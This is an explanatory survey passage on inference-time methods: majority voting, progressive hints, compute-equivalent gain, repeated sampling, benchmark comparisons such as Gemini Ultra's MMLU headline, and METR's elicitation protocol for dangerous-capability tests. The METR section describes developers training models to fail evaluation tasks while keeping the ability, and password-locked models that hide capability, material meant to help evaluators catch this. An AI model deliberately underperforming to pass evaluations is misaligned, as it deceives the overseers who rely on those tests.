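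Majority voting needs more samples when the two most likely answers are close in probability. Lewkowycz and colleagues derive a rough rule that telling them apart with 95% confidence takes up to $4/(p_1-p_2)^2$ samples, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two answers' probabilities. By this rule, 64 samples are enough for a lead of 25 percentage points, while a lead of 10 points can take 400. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first samples, on questions where one answer has a clear lead. Minerva reached 97% of its large-sample accuracy with 16 samples on GSM8K and 64 on MATH.

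A benchmark contains questions of both kinds, so its overall score can rise and then fall as votes are added. For example, if a model has a 0.8 chance of being right on half the questions in a two-option test and a 0.4 chance on the other half, it scores 60% with one answer per question. Five votes raise the score to 63%, because accuracy improves more on the easier questions than it drops on the harder ones. With 41 votes, accuracy on the easier questions is close to 100% but accuracy on the harder ones has kept falling, so the score is about 55%, and it approaches 50% as more votes are added.

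Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this rise and fall when they gave GPT-3.5 high-school physics questions from MMLU. When they split the questions by difficulty, more votes kept improving results on the easy ones and kept worsening them on the hard ones. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

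### Votes don't replace good prompts

Voting improves scores even with a poor prompt, but the prompt still matters. With three separately written sets of worked examples, PaLM scored 56.5%, 54.6% and 54.0% on GSM8K with greedy decoding. Voting raised those scores to 74.4%, 72.1% and 70.4%. Each rose by at least 16 points, but the gap between the best and worst prompt grew from 2.5 points to 4.

Voting raised PaLM's score even more when the prompt used Kojima and colleagues' instruction to think step by step, from 43.0% with one greedy answer to 69.2%. An evaluator comparing the two prompts would find that worked examples scored 13.5 points higher than the instruction with greedy answers, but only about 5 points higher with votes.

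Voting can change whether writing out reasoning seems to help. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% when it answered directly and 79.1% when it wrote out its reasoning. Taking a vote over sampled chains of reasoning raised the score to 86.3%. Reasoning had looked harmful because a single chain sometimes went wrong on questions where most chains reached the right answer.

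How much voting helps depends on how the answers are generated. Wang and colleagues also took votes over greedy answers to 40 different orderings of the same worked examples. LaMDA 137B scored 19.2% on GSM8K this way, compared with 27.7% when it voted over 40 samples from one prompt. When the prompt's worked steps consisted only of equations, voting raised the score from 5.0% to 6.5%. They attribute this small gain to equations being short, which leaves less room for chains to differ, although a low starting score would also limit the gain.

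Adding a weaker model's answers to the vote lowered accuracy. PaLM alone answered 56.5% of GSM8K questions correctly with greedy decoding, but a vote that combined its answers with LaMDA's was correct on 36.9%.

### Do larger models gain more?

Wang and colleagues say that the gains from voting increase with scale. Their GSM8K results, with three ways of expressing the gain, are:

| Model | Parameters | Greedy (%) | Vote (%) | Gain (points) | Vote ÷ greedy | Errors removed (%) |
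|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 3 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 17.1 | 27.7 | 10.6 | 1.62 | 13 |
| GPT-3 code-davinci-001 | 175 billion | 14.6 | 23.4 | 8.8 | 1.60 | 10 |
| GPT-3 code-davinci-002 | 175 billion | 60.1 | 78.0 | 17.9 | 1.30 | 45 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 56.5 | 74.4 | 17.9 | 1.32 | 41 |

The claim roughly holds when the gain is measured in points. It holds more strongly for the share of errors removed, which is the gain divided by the percentage of questions that the greedy answers got wrong. The trend reverses when the gain is measured as a ratio, with UL2 coming closest to doubling its score. Points are the better measure of how many more problems a model will solve, because a model that starts near zero can double its score and still fail almost everything.

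But the table is weak evidence that size causes the difference. The two code-davinci models have the same number of parameters, according to Wang and colleagues, but the later one gained twice as many points. It also gained as much as PaLM, which is three times as large. The models in the table also differ in their training data and methods, and UL2 has a different architecture from the rest.

Easy tests also hide the pattern, because a model that already scores well has little room to improve. On MultiArith, PaLM started at 94.7% and gained fewer than 5 points from voting, while LaMDA gained 24. But voting removed 87% of PaLM's errors and only about 50% of LaMDA's. Voting also can't help a model that never produces the right answer. When asked to join the last letters of four words, UL2 scored 0% both with a single answer and with a vote over 40 sampled answers per question.

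Outside arithmetic, the advantage of the larger models was smaller or absent. On CommonsenseQA, voting removed about 9% of UL2's errors, 12% of LaMDA's and 8% of PaLM's. Everyday-knowledge questions may allow fewer ways to reason to the answer, and with only five options, wrong answers are more likely to match each other. Wang and colleagues' results can't distinguish between these explanations.

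Wang and colleagues made a more informative comparison within one model family by running LaMDA at several sizes. Voting helped at every size, but it helped the smaller versions less. They suggest that some abilities, such as arithmetic, appear only in large enough models. This is consistent with how voting works, since the right answer wins only if it comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

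### Minerva at three sizes

The Minerva models are a second family, tested on harder problems. Each cell below gives the greedy score, the score with voting and the share of errors that voting removed. OCWCourses is a set of 272 undergraduate science and mathematics problems that Lewkowycz and colleagues collected from MIT course materials.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|
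| Minerva 8B | 16.2 → 28.4 (15%) | 14.1 → 25.4 (13%) | 7.7 → 12.5 (5%) |
| Minerva 62B | 52.4 → 68.5 (34%) | 27.6 → 43.4 (22%) | 12.9 → 23.5 (12%) |
| Minerva 540B | 58.8 → 78.5 (48%) | 33.6 → 50.3 (25%) | 17.6 → 30.8 (16%) |

The gain rises with model size on all three tests, both in points and as a share of errors. Differences in set-up probably don't cause this pattern. The largest model had fewer votes than the others on GSM8K and MATH (64 rather than 256 on MATH), which would slightly reduce its gain. It also received only 26 billion tokens of the additional training, compared with 164 billion for the smallest model, and Lewkowycz and colleagues call it highly undertrained.

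Minerva's gains from voting on the science and engineering subjects of MMLU also grew with model size, from 7.8 to 9.6 to 11.1 points. But the baseline picked the most probable option without written reasoning, while the vote used 16 chains of thought, so some of the gain may come from the reasoning rather than the vote.

Together, the two sets of GSM8K results suggest that a model's starting score predicts its gain better than its size does. Minerva 8B started at 16.2% and gained 12 points. LaMDA, with about 17 times as many parameters, started at 17.1% and gained 11. UL2 is larger than Minerva 8B but started at 4.1% and gained 3. The four models that started between 52% and 60% gained 16 to 20 points, although they ranged from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. Size seems to matter mainly because larger models produce the right answer more often, and training on mathematics can have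 the same effect in a small model.

A model's starting score doesn't fully predict how much voting will help, either. PaLM gained 26 points from its lower score with the bare instruction and 18 from its higher score with worked examples. In newer models, the gain also depends heavily on whether the model reasons at length before answering. Going from one sample to eight appears to help three times as much without this reasoning as with it, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. An evaluator who measures the benefit of voting on one model therefore can't add the same number of points to another model's score.

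Voting also changed comparisons between model sizes. Minerva 62B scored 43.4% on MATH with a vote over 256 samples, while the 540B model scored 33.6% with one greedy answer. Those 256 samples take roughly 30 times as much computation as one answer of the same length from the larger model. A ranking based on single answers may not hold for a user who can use more computation on each question.

Voting still missed many correct solutions. Minerva 62B reached the right final answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of MATH questions, about twice its voting score. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected questions that the vote got wrong and only one sample got right, and estimated that about 30% of those samples had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. After excluding such cases, they estimated that the model still solved more than 68% of the questions at least once. So on at least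 a quarter of the questions, the model had produced a sound solution that the vote did not select.

### Feeding answers back as hints

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the model its own earlier answers as hints, whereas voting keeps the samples separate. The model first answers the question without a hint. It then receives the question again, followed by a hint such as "The answer is near to 6", and the software adds each new answer to the hint. The process stops when two consecutive answers agree, so every question takes at least two calls to the model.

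The worked examples in the second prompt show the model how to use the hint. Some include a correct hint and others a wrong one, but every solution reaches the right answer. The examples are meant to get the model to check its earlier answer rather than simply copy it. The hint comes from the model itself, so it doesn't add outside information as a hint about the answer usually would.

How much this helped depended on the prompt. With examples that gave only answers, hints slightly lowered the average score over six tests for both text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003. With Wei and colleagues' worked examples the average gain was about 0.6 points. It was larger with a "complex" prompt, whose examples are harder problems with longer solutions. With that prompt and greedy decoding, the four models compared as follows:

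| Model | GSM8K without hints (%) | GSM8K with hints (%) | Gain (points) | Average gain on six tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 57.6 | 61.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.8 | 85.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the method works better with more powerful models. The gains did grow from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, but they then shrank. GPT-4 had little room to improve on GSM8K, and its gain of 0.6 points is about eight questions. On the harder MATH problems, it gained 3.5 points, from 50.4% to 53.9%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 2.4. As with voting, how much room each model has left to improve affects the comparison.

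A model's training also affected its responses. When the hint was missing, GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes refused to answer and requested one, while text-davinci-003 made one up and continued. GPT-3.5-Turbo also sometimes refused when given more than ten hints, responding that it needed a single hint. These refusals count as wrong answers, but they don't show whether the model could solve the problem.

An experiment with mismatched prompts shows how much hints can change a score. Text-davinci-003 scored about 16% on GSM8K with an answer-only prompt, whose examples gave answers without reasoning. When the first answer came from the complex prompt and the model then used the answer-only prompt with hints, it scored 60.3%. It presumably copied most of the correct answers from the hints, since it rarely found them with the answer-only prompt alone. When the order was reversed, the model recovered from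 most of the bad hints and scored 65.5%, slightly below the 67.0% it scored with the complex prompt and no hints.

Zheng and colleagues also combined hints with voting by sampling several answers in each round. With the complex prompt and five votes, text-davinci-003 scored 73.5% on GSM8K without hints and 76.9% with them. With 40 votes, the scores were 78.1% and 79.0%, so hints added less with 40 votes than with five.

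They present this as a saving in samples, because ten samples per round with hints did as well as a plain vote over 40. Ten samples over an average of 2.15 rounds make about 21.5 samples per question, or 46% fewer than 40. The comparison is less favourable to hints against a plain vote over 20 samples, which already scored 77.7%. With nearly the same number of samples, hints added half a point, or about seven questions.

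In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) later compared several such methods on GPT-3.5 with equal numbers of tokens. Plain self-consistency did best on most of their five datasets, and progressive hints did worst of the methods compared. They did not isolate the cause for hints, but they also studied debates in which copies of a model read one another's answers. The answers became less varied with each round, which made the copies more likely to settle on the same mistake. Progressive hints may have a similar weakness, since an answer the model writes after reading its previous one is not an independent vote.

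## 2023 to 2024: converting gains into training compute and counting repeated attempts

By 2023 there were many ways to raise a trained model's scores, but researchers had measured them on different benchmarks. Ten points on GSM8K may be easier or harder to gain than ten points on MATH, so it was hard to tell which techniques mattered most. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the amount of extra training that would have produced the same gain. They applied it to prompting, voting, tools such as web browsers, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data).

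### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as a technique applied after training. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Measure the score $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the technique.
2. Measure the score $p^*$ of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model would need to reach $p^*$ without the technique.
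4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

Suppose a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations scores 40%, a similar model trained with $10^{25}$ scores 60%, and a new prompt raises the smaller model to 50%. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, reaching 50% by training alone would take $10^{24.5}$ operations, so the gain is $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2. In general, if each tenfold increase in compute adds $s$ points, then

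$$\text{gain} = 10^{(p^* - p)/s}$$

The result depends heavily on $s$. If tenfold compute added 5 points instead of 20, the same 10-point improvement from the prompt would count as a gain of 100.

The third step is the difficult one, because developers don't train extra models just to find $C'$. Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for a small model that, with the technique, beats a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain. In Wei and colleagues' results on GSM8K, PaLM 62B scored 29.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, while PaLM 540B scored 17.9% without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times as much compute, and the gain from chain of thought is at least about nine.

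Davidson and colleagues sometimes fitted a line to scores from several model sizes and extrapolated. A line through just the two PaLM scores without written steps, 9.6% and 17.9%, would put the gain from chain of thought near 200. That is over 20 times the lower bound from the same experiment, so the method behind a given figure matters.

### What the techniques were worth

Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The following estimates are for the techniques closest to prompting and sampling. One-time compute is given as a share of the original training compute, and running compute as a multiple of the usual compute per question.

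| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on several tests | none | up to 10 |
| Checking 100 candidates | over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 |
| Cleaned training data | over 67 on two mathematics tests, about 5 on two others | 10% | 1 |
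| Cleaned data and majority voting | over 2,000 on two mathematics tests, over 6 on two others | 10% | over 64 in mathematics, over 16 elsewhere |

The estimate for checking candidate solutions comes from a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues with GPT-3. They had the model attempt 7,500 training problems, then fine-tuned a copy as a checker to predict whether a solution was right. At test time, the model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, the checker rated them, and the top-rated solution became the answer. A 6-billion-parameter model with this checker beat a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to answer directly.

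Large models also take more compute to run, which affects how worthwhile each technique is. PaLM 540B uses about nine times as much compute per token as PaLM 62B, and written steps make an answer up to ten times longer. So the smaller model with written steps used roughly as much compute per question as the larger one without them, and it scored higher. Checking 100 candidates is less favourable because it multiplies the small model's compute by 200, to about eight times what the large model uses for one answer. It therefore suits someone with a few hard questions better than a company that answers millions.

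### Data or votes?

The 2,000-fold figure comes from Minerva and combines majority voting with the model's additional training data, which Google had cleaned by a method that kept the mathematical notation that ordinary methods strip out. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain with and without the vote by fitting a line to PaLM's scores, and dividing one estimate by the other gives the vote's share:

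| Benchmark | Data alone | Data and vote | Extra factor from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 | about 36 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| MMLU, science subjects | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |

Because the factors multiply, we compare their logarithms. On that scale, the data contributed slightly more than half of the gain on MATH and OCWCourses, and most of it on the other two benchmarks.

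The data's contribution on the two harder tests is well supported, because Minerva 8B outscored PaLM 540B on both, which puts the gain from the data above 67 without extrapolation. No such comparison supports the factor of 700 for majority voting, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. They are probably so high because PaLM improved slowly on MATH as it grew, which made $s$ small, so the formula converted an ordinary gain in points into a very large factor.

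The GSM8K estimate, a factor of 1.2, looks too low. Voting raised Minerva 62B's score on GSM8K by 16 points. With written steps, a ninefold increase in PaLM's size raised its score by 27 points, and at that rate 16 points correspond to a factor of about 3.6. The broad pattern in the table is probably right, but the individual numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and on MATH by much more.

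### How far to trust the estimates

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, generally from one paper per technique, and ran no experiments themselves. The inventors of a technique tend to report the benchmarks on which it does well. The gains are also specific to a domain. Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain above 20 on mathematics and factual questions but did not noticeably improve at translation, even though a translator was among its tools. More training compute usually improves performance across domains, so a gain of 20 on one benchmark is worth less than 20 times the training compute.

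Another problem is that PaLM 540B had too little training data for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher without any technique, so comparisons with PaLM overstate the gains. Davidson and colleagues checked this for chain of thought using scores from newer models with 52 and 175 billion parameters. On seven benchmarks the gain was only 1.2 to 2. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one when neither wrote out steps, so the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05.

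The newer benchmarks contained less mathematics, which also lowers the gain, so the check doesn't refute the factor of 9 for arithmetic. But it does mean that the factor can't be assumed to hold for reasoning in general. The estimate is also partly out of date, since reasoning models now write long chains of thought without being prompted to.

Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but more in their overall finding that cheap techniques can match the gain from increasing training compute 10 to 100 times. They expect combined techniques to give less than the product of their separate gains, though they had too little data to test this. They treat any measured capability as a lower bound because new techniques will keep appearing, and they propose leaving a safety buffer below danger thresholds.

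### Up to 10,000 attempts

One estimate concerns sampling alone. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, writes many programs for each problem, discards those that fail the example tests and submits ten of the rest. A version with 300 million parameters and a million samples per problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 samples. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, so a thousandfold increase in samples improved results at least as much as a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute.

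Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how far this goes on other tasks. They measured pass@k, which they call coverage. Three of their five tasks have automatic checkers:

- MiniF2F-MATH, with 130 competition problems to prove in Lean, a language in which a program can verify proofs;
- CodeContests, with 140 programming-contest problems and test cases;
- SWE-bench Lite, with 300 real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, and the projects' unit tests.

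The other two were random sets of 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, where samples could be checked only against the answer key. Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in every task except SWE-bench Lite. On that task, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts per problem, because each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing files. Brown and colleagues also ran smaller models from the Gemma and Pythia families on MATH and CodeContests.

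Coverage rose with repeated attempts in almost every case. DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. Gemma 2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, but none of the Pythia models solved any problems there in 10,000 attempts.

Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also be cheaper than a single attempt with a stronger one. With the same supporting software, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for a total of $10.80. One attempt per issue solved 24.0% with GPT-4o for $39 and 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $51.

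Very large numbers of attempts make coverage harder to interpret. With repeated attempts, the tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Some of that 57% is probably luck, because many MATH answers are small whole numbers, and a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the right answer has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct GSM8K answers and found that over 90% of the reasoning was sound, but those answers came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a much more capable model working on easier problems. Brown and colleagues also point out that any model that gives every possible text some probability would reach full coverage with unlimited samples. A pass@k score therefore means little unless k is a number of attempts that somebody might realistically make.

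### Why coverage keeps rising

For several models, coverage rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of samples grew tenfold. Brown and colleagues fitted most of the curves with

$$c \approx \exp(-a k^{-b})$$

where $c$ is coverage and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants for each model and task. The fit was poor in some cases, notably for the smaller Llama on the Lean proofs.

This slow rise is surprising at first. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of failing all $k$ attempts is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially, and showed that the average falls more slowly because the problems vary in difficulty.

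Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems that a model solves 1 time in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. With 10 attempts per problem, the model solves most of the easiest group. With 100, it solves nearly all of that group and most of the next. Coverage is 3% with one attempt, 19% with 10, 43% with 100, 68% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. The gains are roughly constant because each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve most of another group.

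Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large $k$ and under mild conditions, coverage follows the fitted curve if and only if the density of problems with a very small $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. When $b$ is small, many problems are extremely hard and coverage rises slowly. An evaluator can therefore estimate the distribution of $p$ from a limited number of samples and use it to predict coverage with more samples. In tests on synthetic data, this method's estimates of $b$ had about a tenth of the error of estimates from fitting the coverage curve directly.

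### Having a right answer and finding it

On the three tasks with automatic checkers, Brown and colleagues could count every rise in coverage as a rise in solved problems. For MATH, they tried three ways to choose an answer without the answer key: taking a majority vote, taking the answer rated highest by a reward model (a separate model trained to score responses), and weighting the votes by those ratings.

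With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, while the best of the three selection methods improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. At 10,000 samples, the model had produced the right answer to all but two of the 128 problems, but without the answer key, the best method identified it for only about two-fifths of them. The gap between coverage and selection, which Lewkowycz and colleagues had also found with Minerva, widened with more samples.

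Automatic checking can also misjudge answers. Thirty-four of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that could pass or fail the same code on different runs, though leaving those issues out did not change the trend. On CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. The answer key for one GSM8K problem listed $3 instead of the correct $3.50. The 70-billion-parameter Llama never produced $3 in 10,000 attempts, so it was marked as failing the problem, while the smaller model did produce $3 and was marked correct.

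Tests that accept some wrong answers limit what repeated attempts can achieve. If a model writes a correct program 10% of the time and a faulty program that passes the tests 5% of the time, two-thirds of the programs that pass are correct, and more attempts don't change that proportion. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first try will stay ahead however many samples the weaker one draws.

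Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task, accepted those that passed the original tests, and then ran much more thorough tests. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often, and several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples.

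The best number of attempts also depends on how much harm a mistake does. In the example, if a hidden bug does more than twice as much harm as a correct program does good, it is better not to use the model at all. When Stroebl and colleagues accounted for such harm, the best number of attempts was often below 10 even if computation was free, because wrong solutions are most likely to pass the tests on problems that need many attempts. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. It does not apply to proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs.

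These results qualify the 56% score on SWE-bench Lite. The same tests selected the winning attempt and graded it, and a programmer with a new bug often has no test for it yet. The comparison with the 43% system is also uneven, because that system had one attempt and no help from the tests.

### Gemini Ultra and the 90% headline

The choice of method can also decide which of two models appears better. On 6 December 2023, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced in *Introducing Gemini* that Google's Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts, whose estimated score is 89.8%. They compared this with 86.4% for GPT-4, but GPT-4's score came from a prompt with five worked examples, while Gemini Ultra's came from 32 sampled chains of thought per question.

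*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, describes the procedure. The model writes 32 chains of reasoning for a question. If the share that agree on an answer is above a threshold, that answer counts. Otherwise, the model's greedy answer without written reasoning counts. Google chose the threshold using validation questions separate from the test.

The report also has scores for both models with each method:

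| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 32 chains of thought | 90.04 | 87.29 |

On MMLU, GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points with five examples, but Gemini Ultra led by about the same amount with 32 chains. Changing the method added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score and only 0.9 to GPT-4's. Much of Gemini Ultra's gain came from the fallback rule. According to the report's appendix, it scored 84.0% with greedy answers, 85.0% with 32 chains alone and 90.0% with the full procedure. Many MMLU questions test knowledge more than reasoning, and written steps can lower accuracy on them, so it helps to use the steps only when the chains agree.

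Critics soon objected to the mismatch. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Gemini Ultra was ahead only with the more complex method. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* called the comparison flawed, but also reported that Google's Jeff Dean had replied that the technical report compares the models on equal terms and Gemini Ultra still wins with 32 chains. Dean was right about the report, but the objection to the announcement stands, because its headline suggested that Gemini Ultra was the better choice even for a user who wanted a single quick answer, when GPT-4 would have served that user better.

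Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, then applied more elaborate prompting to GPT-4. Its method, Medprompt, picks suitable worked examples for each question and combines the answers from several calls to the model. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports that GPT-4's MMLU score rose from 86.4% to 89.1% with five calls and 89.56% with 20. An extended version reached 90.10%, 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra, or about eight more correct answers on a test of about 14,000 questions. The work took a couple of days.

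Microsoft's result shows that GPT-4 could score higher than 86.4%, but not that it was a better model than Gemini Ultra. As Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* pointed out, Microsoft couldn't try the new method on Gemini Ultra because it had no access to the model. Each company had put more work into its own model than into its rival's.

Outside testers had trouble reproducing even the simpler scores. Akter and colleagues (2023) tested the smaller Gemini Pro in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* and found that chain of thought lowered its MMLU score. They measured 64.1% with five examples and 60.6% with chain of thought, while Google reported 71.8% and 79.13%, according to The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study*. Google's 79.13% used eight chains and the fallback rule. Safety filters may explain some of the remaining difference,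 because the testers counted blocked answers as wrong.

A year later, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason, outscored GPT-4 with Medprompt's elaborate prompts on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* reports 96.0% for o1-preview and 90.2% for GPT-4 with Medprompt.

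## 2023 to 2025: elicitation enters dangerous-capability tests

Google and Microsoft worked hard to raise their models' MMLU scores because a high score helps to sell a model. Developers have the opposite incentive in dangerous-capability evaluations, where a high score can delay a release or require them to pay for more safeguards. A low score takes no effort, since an untuned model with poor tools will fail most tasks. Evaluators therefore needed rules for how hard someone must try to make a model succeed before its failure counts as evidence that it lacks the capability. In the podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (AXRP, 2024), METR's founder said that a benchmark is usually just a data set, while METR was writing something more like a protocol. The evaluator first removes avoidable failures on one set of tasks, and only then scores the model on another set.

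### Fixable failures and real limits

METR (2024) published guidelines for elicitation in dangerous-capability tests in March 2024. The guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what someone could get out of the model with a moderate amount of further effort, without making the evaluator do all of that work in advance. This matters because an outsider may fine-tune a stolen model, and users of a popular model will try many prompts. METR's other reason for active elicitation was that it makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping the underlying ability.

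At a minimum, the evaluator fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools. The model also gets room for a chain of thought, a command line and some way to keep track of a long task. It should not be noticeably worse at these basics than earlier models. The evaluator then runs it on the development tasks, reads the failures and sorts them into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. They include software bugs, refusals on ethical grounds, and answers that the model hands in unchecked with most of its token budget left.
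- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, for example.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for the task at hand that could do damage elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

This continues until no spurious failures are left and the evaluator has dealt with all the major causes of failure, or with the five most important ones if new kinds keep appearing. The model attempts the test tasks only after this. If a spurious failure occurs during the test, the evaluator may fix it and run the task again, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success, but real failures still count as failures.

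Counting a refusal as a success makes sense if the question is what an outsider could do with the model, because a small amount of fine-tuning will usually remove a refusal. METR treats missing knowledge similarly. If a model fails because it lacks a fact that would help on every task, such as today's date or how the tools work, the failure is spurious and the evaluator can put the fact in the prompt. If the fact matters only for one task, its absence is a real limit, and the evaluator can't supply it because that would give the model part of the solution.

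Much depends on how evaluators classify failures, and two careful people could disagree about a given run. METR counts a behavioural failure as spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and if it recurs in the same direction. METR acknowledges that misclassification can raise or lower the score. The effect can be very large. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, counting one disputed kind of run as successes raised its estimate of the length of task the model could handle to more than 270 hours of human work. METR considered none of its three estimates robust, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

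The guidelines include several checks on the evaluator's work. Someone reads every test run that fell short of full marks and records why. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests overfitting. Evaluators can also try the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure works, it should recover the hidden ability without the password. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR had not yet run a full evaluation along these lines and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

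### A margin for later improvement

METR also wrote an example protocol that turns the results into one number. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from 1 to 4 minutes at the bottom to 64 to 256 hours at the top. The evaluator works out the average success rate at each level, adds up the seven averages to get $L$, and converts the sum into a length of time in hours:

$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}$$

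For example, if a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in the first five levels and on none in the last two, $L$ is 3.34 and $H$ is about 1.7 hours. METR asks for a token budget worth at least twice what a person would cost for the same task. To show that a model is below a threshold, an evaluator should repeat the runs until the whole 95% confidence interval is below it.

The evaluator then adjusts the score upward for improvements that could follow the test. METR set no fixed margin, because the right size depends on the decision. A developer who plans to publish the weights has to allow for any fine-tuning outsiders might do, while one who plans a larger training run has to allow for the extra training. Even a gain of ten percentage points from better elicitation at five of the seven levels would raise $L$ by 0.5 and double $H$. As a very cautious rule, METR suggested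 that a score under one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely, even after a fourfold increase in training. Current frontier models score far above one hour.

To get a rough idea of how large the margin should be, METR (2024) measured the effect of post-training on GPT-4. It gave a series of agents 195 fairly easy tasks in areas such as programming, research and question answering, with up to 500,000 tokens per task. With a simple agent program, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's post-training, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. That gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best agent program.

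METR then worked hard to improve the agent. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and had the model propose eight actions at each step, from which a reward model chose the best. The success rate rose only to 38%. This gain was not statistically significant, but each score had a margin of error of about six points, so the true gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points.

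The first round of competent training therefore seems to matter most. A developer who tests an unfinished model could see something like the 5% and miss the 30%. METR also found that two public agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own simple one, so an evaluator can easily get a lower score by using a standard tool.

The 8-point figure is a poor guide to the largest gain outsiders could achieve. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training on human demonstrations. The tasks also resembled everyday work, for which OpenAI had presumably already tuned the model, so there may be more room for improvement on dangerous tasks. However, METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and a better prompt would have narrowed the gap between 5% and 30%. If a developer's own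 team can't find large gains in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that there are no easy ones. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and later progress with agents could make the same improvement easy to achieve.

### Counting an expert's help in bits

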